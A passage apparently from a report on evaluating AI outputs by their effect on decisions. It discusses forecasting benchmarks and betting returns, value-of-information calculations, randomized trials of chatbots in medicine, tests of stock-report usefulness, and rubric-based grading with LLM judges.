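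They also found that a model's score varied more between topics than between versions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics, its best large category, while the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 there, its worst. These figures are rough because there were only 34 geopolitics questions. Still, a buyer with questions on one topic should not assume that the model with the best average is best for that topic.

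### Market return

A third way to score a forecast is to measure the returns from betting on it. Yang and colleagues built Prophet Arena to compare the Brier score, calibration and betting returns on the same forecasts. It uses live events from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each event has one or more yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that could win a championship. A search program collects news, and every model receives the same articles and market prices. Differences between the models should therefore come from how they use the information, not from how well they search. The researchers left out forecasts made in the last three hours before an outcome, when access to live news matters more than judgment.

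The return is the average payout from spending a hypothetical $1 in every market, so anything below 1 is a loss. The $1 buys whichever side is better value according to the model's forecast. A contract pays $1 if its side wins, so a price of $0.60 for "yes" implies a probability of about 60%. The table covers 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return |
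|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

The ranking depends on the metric. Grok 4 is second of the five models by Brier score and fourth by return. The market prices have a better Brier score than four of the models but the worst calibration error in the table. Some differences are too small to mean much, especially those between the three best-calibrated models.

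Brier scores and returns can rank forecasts differently because the choice of bet depends only on which side of the price a forecast falls. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.70, with "yes" priced at $0.60 and "no" at $0.40. A forecast of 0.59 has an expected Brier score of 0.222 but leads to a bet on "no", with an expected return of 0.30/0.40 = $0.75 per dollar bet. A forecast of 0.95 has a worse (higher) expected score of 0.273 but leads to a bet on "yes", with an expected return of 0.70/0.60 ≈ $1.17 per dollar bet.

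No model in the table broke even. GPT-5 came closest, losing about six cents on the dollar, while the interval for Claude Sonnet 4 (0.808 to 1.010) just includes a small profit. These losses are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the rule requires a bet in every market, even when the forecast and the price nearly agree. A real trader would decline most of those bets. Some models did better than the market well before an event, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached and traders reacted to news.

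Models that traded with real money also made losses. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes another team's experiment, Prediction Arena, in which six leading models traded for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take this large difference between exchanges as a sign that profit measures more than forecasting. Profit also depends on when a trader buys, how much they stake and how much risk they accept.

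Large trading profits are weak evidence of skill when the company reporting them sells the forecasting system. Suppose a founder truthfully reports turning $100 into $10,000. A trader with no skill, betting at fair odds, has at most a 1 in 100 chance of doing this, so if 1,000 people tried, as many as ten might succeed by luck. Founders whose systems lost money have little reason to publicise it. A trading program can also profit by reacting faster than other traders.

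Return is close to what matters to a trader, but a clinic doesn't trade on forecasts and needs to know whether a forecast would change the treatment it chooses.

### Questions that decisions need

Benchmarks tend to contain the questions that are easiest to collect and resolve. Sport made up 76% of the events in Prophet Arena's October 2025 results, although Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after rebalancing the topics. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. Good Judgment, which takes its topics from decision-makers, complains that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi will score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. Dominus found that about half of the market questions were nearly settled by the time anyone forecast them,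 with prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

Metaculus asks about a wider range of subjects, including health, law and the economy. But it has to publish results each season, so its spring questions covered only events that would resolve by May. A hospital deciding whether to build a new ward needs forecasts for the next twenty years, and no benchmark can score those in time to be useful.

The most important gap is in forecasting the effects of the decision itself. Benchmarks usually score the probability a model gives to an event, such as more than 5% of the clinic's patients relapsing this winter. The manager, who is choosing between five-day and ten-day courses, needs a forecast for each option, and the decision depends mostly on the difference between the two forecasts.

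A forecaster can be good at estimating probabilities but bad at estimating how much they differ between two options. If the true relapse rates are 6% with five days of treatment and 5% with ten, and a clinic would accept up to two extra relapses per 100 patients in return for fewer side effects, it should switch to five days.

| Forecaster | Five days | Ten days | Difference | Decision | Average squared error |
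|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 6% | 5% | 1 point | Switch | 0 |
| First | 11% | 10% | 1 point | Switch | 0.0025 |
| Second | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3 points | Stay | 0.000125 |

The first forecaster's estimates have twenty times the squared error of the second's, but they lead to the right decision because both are too high by the same amount. The second forecaster's estimates are much closer to the truth on each rate but lead to the wrong decision.

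Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If the clinic switches to five days, nobody will find out how many of the same patients would have relapsed after ten. Comparing clinics that switched with clinics that didn't won't solve this if the ones that switched had healthier patients. The clinic could score both forecasts fairly by assigning patients to the two courses at random, but that would mean running its own trial.

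de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that a single probability is hard to use even when it is accurate. People making a decision also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, and expects AI to help, since a model can answer dozens of follow-up questions for which a panel of human forecasters would be too slow and expensive. This is plausible, but the scores on ForecastBench and FutureEval grade the probabilities and leave the explanations unmarked.

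### The case for live questions

Live forecasting questions nevertheless have a great advantage over nearly every other benchmark. Their outcomes don't exist yet, so a model can't have memorised them and the benchmark's maker can't write a wrong answer key. Grading needs no reference text and usually little judgment, although sites sometimes settle questions wrongly. A model may have seen the questions on a medical exam during training, but this can't explain the Metaculus results, in which bots nearly matched professionals on events that hadn't happened yet, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. These results are good evidence that AI systems can forecast a wide range of short-term events.

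A live test can still reward reckless forecasts when many of its questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about American policy in 2025 that forecasters must answer before the 2024 election. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer depends on who wins and that each side has an even chance. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25, where 0 is perfect. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question with certainty, scoring either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad, but if ten gamblers pick sides at random, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score and top the ranking. It is unclear whether current models behave like this. Testing the same system over several separate periods would reveal such gambling, because a gambler is unlikely to keep guessing right.

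Live tests also need many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a test needs about 350 resolved forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 Brier points over the market, and about four times as many for an advantage of 0.01. A clinic testing a system on its own questions, such as next month's number of relapses, could use the first figure as a rough guide. At one question a week, the test would take almost seven years. Twenty clinics that pooled their questions could collect that many forecasts in about four months, but the same winter's infections would affect all of them, so they would need more forecasts to learn as much.

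## Whether people decide better with the output

An accurate forecast can leave a clinic's treatment unchanged, and a correct answer can mislead a reader who misunderstands it. To find out whether an output helps, we have to compare the choices people make with it to the choices they would make without it. Decision theory gives a way to calculate the most an output could improve a choice, and trials with real users measure the actual improvement.

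### The value of information

The value of information is the expected result of the best choice with the output minus the expected result of the best choice without it. Let a be the action, y the unknown fact, s what the output reports and u(a, y) how good the result is. Then

value = E[maxₐ E[u(a, y) | s]] − maxₐ E[u(a, y)]

For the first term, we choose the best action for each possible output and average the results over those outputs. For the second, we choose the single action that looks best given what we already know.

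Suppose again that the clinic would accept up to two extra relapses per 100 patients in return for fewer side effects. If the five-day course causes d extra relapses per 100 patients, switching to it is worth 2 − d and staying with ten days is worth 0. The manager knows from older research that d is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, so switching has an expected worth of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. The manager then uses a model to summarize the new trial, and the output correctly gives d as 1, with an accurate citation. This settles the manager's only uncertainty, but the manager would have switched without the output or if it had given d as 0. The expected worth with the output is therefore still 1.5, so the output's value is zero.

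The same kind of answer is valuable if the older research leaves more room for doubt. Suppose d is 1 with probability 0.7 and 6 with probability 0.3. Switching is now worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so without further information the manager stays with ten days. If the model identifies the true figure with probability q, a manager who switches only when it reports 1 can expect

0.7 × q × 1 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 4 = 1.9q − 1.2

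| Chance that the output is right | Expected result of following it | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 60% | −0.06 | 0 |

An output that is right 60% of the time does better than a coin toss, but the manager's best response is to ignore it, so its value is zero. A manager who follows it anyway does slightly worse than one who never asked. The value of information can't be negative because it assumes the best possible use, but an output can still make a real user's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws this distinction and notes that people may misread an AI's recommendation or give it too much or too little weight.

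The same paper argues that a better benchmark score is evidence that a model's output is more valuable by itself, but a person who already knows something needs the output to be valuable in combination with that knowledge. Suppose a doctor is right about 85 cases in 100. A model that is right about 80 cases, all among those 85, can't correct any of the doctor's mistakes. A model that is right about only 60 cases, including all 15 that the doctor gets wrong, could help a lot if the doctor can tell when to defer to it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people improved more with a model that had more information to add to their own.

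### The Oxford trial

The most thorough test of whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions is a University of Oxford study of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

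The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and could send it as many messages as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants read up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

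The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions directly. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Chose the right action, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
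| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so it succeeded a little under half the time. The groups did not differ reliably in their choice of action, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

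The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates how much was lost between model and user. A response earned full credit if any condition it listed was relevant, so longer lists had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action doesn't have this problem because everyone picked one of five options, and the gap there was much smaller, at about 12 points or a little more. The comparison with the control group is also fairer, and it is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot instead of a search engine. On that comparison, the models did not help with either question.

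Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant supplied more later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Across all the conversations, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then named, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

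The participants were only imagining an illness, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. But more medical knowledge could not have helped the models much in naming conditions, because they already named them in about 95% of cases when they had the full facts. A newer model would have to be better at getting those facts from people and at explaining its conclusions.

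### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

A benchmark would still be useful if it predicted where people would go wrong. To test this, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions from MedQA about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% needed to pass. Their exam accuracy was higher than the accuracy of participants using them to name conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and to choose an action in 26 of 30. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

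The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' scores. A model's exam score on gallstones, for example, did little to predict how well people using that model handled the gallstones scenario. This is good evidence against using MedQA to find which topics a chatbot is safe on, although some topics had very few questions (tinnitus had only six). It is weaker evidence against using MedQA to choose between models, because three models are too few to show whether models with higher exam scores generally help people more.

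Simulated patients are a cheaper alternative to human participants. The researchers told a language model to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the human results. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

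If simulations predicted human results perfectly, people would do ten points better on a scenario where simulated patients did ten points better, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, and all zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. A developer who relied on these simulations to find the dangerous scenarios would have examined the wrong ones. A better simulation, such as one that left out symptoms as often as people do, might predict human results more closely, but the developer would need human data to know whether it did.

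### From 95% to 34%

Raman and colleagues, who divided the gap in this trial into two roughly equal parts, also break it down into three steps.

| Situation | Success in naming a relevant condition | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives the doctors' full scenario | 95% | – |
| The model receives a single message in a participant's words | 83% | 12 points |
| The model and participant exchange several messages | 64% | 19 points |
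| The participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The first drop comes from replacing the doctors' words with the participants', which were often vaguer or less complete. The second comes from replacing one message with a conversation. The transcripts suggest some reasons why more conversation made the models less successful. Participants often asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and in two of the 30 conversations the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as it received more information.

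For both of these steps, Raman and colleagues compared the models' success under two conditions. They calculated the last 30 points by subtracting the trial's final result, 34%, from the 64% that remained after the first two steps, and they attributed this difference to a person, not the model, making the final decision. Nobody tested that step by itself, which would have required keeping the conversations the same and changing only who gave the answer.

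This remainder could have several causes. Some participants may have distrusted a correct suggestion, and others may have forgotten it or thought it irrelevant. The remainder could also arise without any distrust. If 64% of conversations contained one correct suggestion and one wrong one, and each participant reported one of the two at random, 32% of participants would name a relevant condition, which is very close to the actual result. In that case, the best remedy would be a model that made clear which of its suggestions was most likely, and encouraging people to trust the model more would achieve little.

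The size of the remainder also depends on the method. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations by the original paper's count, about 69% on average. Using that average would leave 35 points instead of 30. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the individual steps would change if taken in a different order.

### A trial in which doctors improved

Doctors have more of the knowledge needed to judge a model's suggestions, but early results with them were also disappointing. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) reports a trial of 50 doctors working through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

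The more recent *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit. It tested an assistant, running on Llama 4 Scout, that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

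The counts in the paper also allow us to work out how much better the physicians could have done with the same outputs.

| Rule for the final answer | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the physician's first answer | 521 | 70.8% |
| Let the physician decide after seeing the assistant's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always use the assistant's answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| Use whichever answer is right, if either is | 692 | 94.0% |

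The last rule requires knowing which answer is right, so nobody could follow it in practice. It gives an upper limit of 23 points on what the assistant's answers could have added, and the physicians gained about half of that. They would have gained more by always deferring to the assistant on these questions. But the questions came from public exam-style benchmarks, where models perform best, so this is a poor argument for deferring to the assistant about a patient.

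Physicians switched to the assistant's answer much more often when they thought at least one citation supported it. When the assistant was right and the physician was wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases with apparent support and 34.0% without it. When the assistant was wrong and the physician was right, they gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases with apparent support and 2 of 25 without it. These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to read its citations as supportive. The difference is still large enough to concern clinics, because physicians who check the sources are doing what we would advise.

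The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so part of the improvement may come from a second look. The second look is unlikely to explain much of it, because physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and all 110 corrections matched the assistant's answer.

### Better notes and unchanged patients

A patient's health depends on much more than the right answer to an exam question. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The advice appeared automatically as the officers filled in the patient's record. The main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days.

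Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the group with advice and 2.0% of 4,654 in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the model. But the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with no effect. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

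Experts who reviewed notes from 2,000 consultations were more likely to approve the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had the model's advice. The odds of approval were about 1.7 times as high for each. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool at the same company, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Someone who read only that study could reasonably have expected the tool to improve patients' health.

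One explanation is that patients did benefit, but too little for the trial to detect. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, and when only 2% of treatments fail, perfect advice can prevent at most two failures per 100 patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in rare events such as hospital admission. The model may also have had benefits outside the main outcome. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

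Another possibility is that reviewers see improvements in the notes that would not matter to the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician at the clinic examined the same patients independently, treated them, and later rated both versions of each plan without being told which was which.

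The health workers said the feedback helped them give better care to 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. The physicians who had met the patients saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which chance could explain. The share of plans that lacked a needed drug was 38%, and the feedback reduced it by 2.5 points.

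Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, but only from the written records. By their ratings, the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after the feedback. By the on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients' plans, it fell by 3.6 points, which could again be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues trace the disagreement mainly to patients with high blood pressure. The academic doctors thought the extra treatment the model recommended would help these patients more than the on-site physicians did. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks. But the on-site physicians had spoken to the patients and may have known that the patients would not follow a more demanding treatment.

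Laboratory tests gave a measure that did not depend on either group's opinion. After reading the model's feedback, the health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and one test of each kind was positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the feedback included advice to confirm malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

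The health workers did little to filter the advice. Of the changes the model recommended, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the changes the workers made. The figures are approximate because they depend on the physician's plan being correct and on GPT-5's classification of the recommendations. Even so, they give little support to the common claim that a model's mistakes are harmless because a person makes the final decision.

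All of these trials used models available by mid-2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the trials don't measure how much today's models would help. They do show that ratings of notes and users' satisfaction can improve while patients' outcomes stay about the same, and a newer model would not make those ratings or satisfaction scores any more reliable.

### Trading on market digests

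Stock trading gives quicker feedback than medicine because anyone can check a prediction against the next day's prices. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) graded market reports by the trading decisions people made after reading them. They collected 30 days of morning briefs and closing analyses of the Taiwanese market by financial journalists. They also had GPT-4o write two sets of reports, one from news about the most active stocks and the other from news about the stocks the journalists had discussed.

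Three people and three language models read the reports and picked stocks they were confident would rise or fall by the close of trading (for morning briefs) or by the next day's opening (for closing reports). A prediction counted as correct only if the price moved at least about half a percent in the predicted direction. The table shows the average accuracy of each group of three.

| Report and reader | Journalists' text | GPT-4o, most active stocks | GPT-4o, journalists' stocks |
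|---|---|---|---|
| Morning brief, people | 36.9% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Morning brief, models | 42.0% | 45.2% | 44.5% |
| Closing report, people | 46.9% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Closing report, models | 61.9% | 55.6% | 57.8% |

For the closing reports, people and models ranked the three texts in opposite orders. The journalists' text was the most useful to the models and the least useful to the people. How useful a text is therefore depends on who reads it. Huang and colleagues recommend language models as standard test readers because the models' decisions are easier to reproduce. But their results suggest that such a test could pick the wrong text for people, much as the simulated patients misrepresented real ones.

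The evidence is limited, however. The study had only three human investors, so one person can change the result. The highest accuracy was 75%, for one investor using closing reports about the most active stocks, and without that investor the average for those reports would fall from 57.8% to 49.2%. The horizon of a day or less keeps other influences small, but it leaves out most of what long-term investors care about, and accuracy does not measure how much each trade gained or lost. No investor traded without a report, so the study can compare the reports but cannot measure how much any of them helped.

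The experiment also does not test the claim that motivates it, that word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE are poor indicators of whether a text leads to good decisions. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research for that claim, but they do not calculate overlap scores for their own reports, so they cannot check whether the scores correlate with trading results. According to the abstract, teams of people and models outperformed either alone, but the results in the paper cover only people and models trading separately. The lasting contribution is the method, which a researcher could repeat with more investors, a group without reports and an overlap score for each text.

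### When the user makes the mistake

A developer might object that these trials count other people's errors against the model. If a patient leaves out a symptom, or reads correct advice and ignores it, the output was still as good as it could have been, and the patient's error doesn't make it inaccurate.

The objection is right about accuracy, which is a property of the answer, but fitness for a decision also depends on who will use the answer and what else they could use. An accurate answer may still be a bad one to give people if most of them misread it, especially if they do better with other sources. In the Oxford study, participants who used their ordinary sources named relevant conditions more often than those who used a language model.

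Random assignment also weakens the objection, because careless and forgetful people were about equally common in every group and so cannot explain why one group did worse than another. The difference must come from what each group had to work with, including how well it suited people who are sometimes careless. Researchers can use the same reasoning to test how a model communicates. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), three groups of patients prepared for a medical appointment with the same app, and only the instructions given to the model differed. If patients in one group prepare better, the difference comes from how the model communicated with them.

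Some apparent user errors are also partly failures of the output. People without medical training can't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor asks. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (American Academy of Family Physicians, 2026) argues that chatbots need to become much better at asking for information that patients don't realise is relevant. OpenAI made a related point in response to a critical study of ChatGPT Health, saying that the study did not reflect typical use because the product is designed for conversations in which people add context (Advisory Board, 2026). That is a fair criticism of a test that allows only one message, but it doesn't apply to the Oxford trial, where participants could continue the conversation for as long as they wanted.

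The objection does succeed against the conclusion that a disappointing trial shows the output had nothing to offer. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) counts information as valuable if someone could in theory use it to decide better, whether or not anyone did. The dermatology assistant's answers had much value that the physicians did not use. Clearer presentation or some training could help in such a case, but no training would help the manager benefit from an answer that could not change the choice.

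The objection is also stronger when the people in a trial differ from the people who will use the model. The clinic's doctors would notice missing facts that a member of the public would not, so the Oxford results probably underestimate how well the doctors would do with the same models. The dermatology study is a closer comparison. If its results carry over, the doctors would make better decisions on average, but a wrong recommendation with a convincing citation could still lead them to abandon a correct decision.

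## Rubrics, staged testing and real-work outcomes

Trials with real users measure decisions directly, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have proposed cheaper tests that show more than a single accuracy or similarity score.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric can catch the omissions that a claim-by-claim check misses, because a grader decides whether the output meets each criterion on a list. A rubric for the clinic's antibiotic question might look like this:

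| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Reports that the trial and the guideline disagree | +9 |
| Notes that the trial excluded people with weakened immune systems | +9 |
| Gives the relapse rate for each course | +5 |
| Mentions the saving in pills | +2 |
| Recommends five days for every patient | −9 |

The score is

(points for criteria met − points for listed mistakes made) / all available positive points

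The bare answer "five days for everyone" scores −9/25, or −0.36. An answer that reports the disagreement and the relapse rates but makes no recommendation scores 14/25, or 0.56. An answer that meets all four positive criteria but still recommends five days for every patient scores 16/25, or 0.64. The third answer is more dangerous than the second but scores higher because its extra detail outweighs the penalty. A clinic using such a rubric should look at serious mistakes separately, or reject any answer that makes one.

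### Planning from contradictory files

The points and formula above come from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which applies them to military planning. In mission analysis, an early step in US planning, staff read all the available documents and define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with 10 to 12 documents and a rubric of 74 to 170 items. Some reports in the documents are unconfirmed, and some figures conflict between sources. One rubric item deducts 9 points if a model's brief treats an Iranian proxy's responsibility as confirmed when the intelligence summary gives it only moderate confidence.

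The best of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the 16 main models, the pass rate was 58% for facts stated in a single document, 49% for points that required combining several facts, and 33% for judgments the model had to infer. At least 60% of the failures were omissions and about 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, although the researchers' keyword method left 28% unclassified.

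One brief by Claude Opus 5 shows why other checks would miss such failures. The documents name seven governments that might help in a crisis over Cuba. The brief cites the relevant paragraph three times but refers only to "willing regional partners". Its citations are correct, but planners reading it would not know which governments to contact.

Longer briefs have room for more of the required points, so the researchers cut every brief off at 3,000 words. Without this limit, the average score rose by about 0.10 and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first. The rank correlation between a model's average length and its score also rose, from 0.26 to 0.70. A rubric without a length limit can therefore favour a model that includes as many points as possible, even though a busy manager may miss the most important one in a long brief.

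### Can a language model apply the rubric?

A language model, GPT-5.6, graded all the briefs. To check its grading, four qualified planners independently graded the same 190 items. The planners split two against two on 26 of them, and GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority on 78% of the rest. Its kappa was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This slightly overstates the agreement, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same items to choose GPT-5.6's instructions. The average kappa between two planners was only 0.43, so GPT-5.6 was about as consistent with the planners as they were with each other, which is a modest standard because they often disagreed.

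The judge was least reliable on the most serious mistakes. The published percentages imply that most planners found the mistake in 2 of 22 such items, while the judge found it in 10, including those 2. Confusing wording was part of the problem, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. The researchers corrected 13 items before grading the benchmark, so the judge may have become more accurate. Still, their figure of about two critical mistakes per brief could be too high.

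The choice of judge affects models' scores more than their ranking. Claude Opus 5, used as a judge, agreed with the planners' majority on only 65% of items, yet it ranked ten models in nearly the same order as GPT-5.6 did (a rank correlation of 0.94). None of the three judges tested favoured models from its own company by more than 0.03. But some judges gave higher scores overall. On the same briefs, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.57 when GPT-5.6 was the judge and 0.65 when it judged itself. A buyer who required a minimum score of 0.6 would reject the model with GPT-5.6 as the judge but accept it with Claude Opus 5.

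Agreement about individual items also doesn't show that the rubric measures the right thing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that a higher score means a better mission analysis. Experts would have to read the documents and rate whole briefs to show this. The study also has no briefs written by people, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. We therefore can't tell whether 62% is better or worse than a typical staff would score.

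### More than one reasonable decision

Graders also need a way to handle questions with several good answers. *TimeSage-MT* (Kong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how models analyse data recorded over time, such as health or energy data, in conversations of up to 20 turns. Programs check most of the numbers and code. The hardest 60 of the 240 tasks end in a decision, which GPT-5.4 grades for validity, reasoning and completeness. In the grading instructions, the reference answer is described as "one valid decision, not the only correct decision".

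This avoids the fault of the one-word key in the steroid example, but it gives the judge more discretion. In one comparison, GPT-5.3-Codex and Qwen3.5-122B each scored 63 out of 100 for their decisions, but only 39 and 37 overall. A decision can be right even if some of the numbers behind it are wrong, so the decision and overall scores could both be accurate. The judge might also score reasonable-sounding recommendations too generously. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3-Codex a library of ready-made analysis routines, its overall score rose to 45, mainly because of gains on the two measures that GPT-5.4 grades. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better analysis rather than better presentation.

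*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) limits the judge's discretion by listing acceptable alternatives in advance. Its 500 tasks ask for decisions about AI research, such as which direction to pursue, using only papers published before a given date. Later papers provide the answers. The researchers score each output separately for factual accuracy, match with later developments, support from the earlier papers and persuasiveness. To score persuasiveness, they collected three human ratings for each of 1,200 answers and trained a small statistical model to predict those ratings.

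Separate scores can show when a well-supported answer reaches the wrong conclusion. One research plan scored 0.89 out of 1 for support but only 0.20 for its match with later developments. It ranked a problem in testing AI systems last because the tools were immature, but the reference ranked it first. For GPT-5.2, adding a search of earlier papers raised persuasiveness from 0.69 to 0.73 but barely changed the match with later developments (0.619 to 0.624).

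However, an answer can match what researchers did next and still be a bad choice, because a field can rush into a poor direction and a small team might do better on a problem that others neglect. The reference answers in *ForeSci* are therefore better evidence about forecasting research trends than about which research is worth doing.

### Good reports and investment returns

In *Herculean*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the quality of investment reports with the results of acting on them. Thirty combinations of a model and an agent framework (the software that lets a model use tools) wrote weekly reports on four American shares, and each report gave a rating from "strong buy" to "strong sell". A language model wrote a separate rubric for each report, and another model call graded the report against it. This is much cheaper than hiring experts. Model costs for the whole study,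 which also covered trading, hedging and auditing, were about $5,500. But nobody manually checked the rubrics. A second judge agreed closely with the first, although Peng and colleagues warn that both may prefer fluent writing and miss subtle errors.

Report quality did not reliably predict the return from following the ratings. The system with the best reports averaged 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but based on the published figures, following its ratings lost about 2.6% on average. Holding the four shares, which all fell during the three months tested, would have lost about 13.5%. The study did not demonstrate a connection between rubric scores and better investment decisions, though with only four shares and one falling market, it could easily have missed a real one.

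### Benchmark cards and staged testing

Instead of designing a better score, a buyer can ask what would have to be true for an existing score to apply. Raman and colleagues propose a "BenchmarkCard", a short form on which a benchmark's makers describe what it tests. The buyer then compares each answer with the intended use. For the clinic and an exam-style benchmark, the result might be:

| Question on the card | Benchmark | Clinic |
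|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Testing medical knowledge | Choosing a treatment protocol |
| Who wrote the examples? | Experienced doctors | The clinic's manager |
| Do they contain all the facts needed? | Yes | Not always |
| Single messages or conversations? | Single messages | Conversations |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the doctors decide |
| What outcome does it measure? | Correct answers | Relapses and side effects |

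The differences guide a sequence of tests, which starts with the cheapest:

1. Test the model on the benchmark and use the card to list the differences.
2. Collect some real conversations between the manager and the model.
3. Measure how much worse the model does in these conversations, and improve it if the drop is large.
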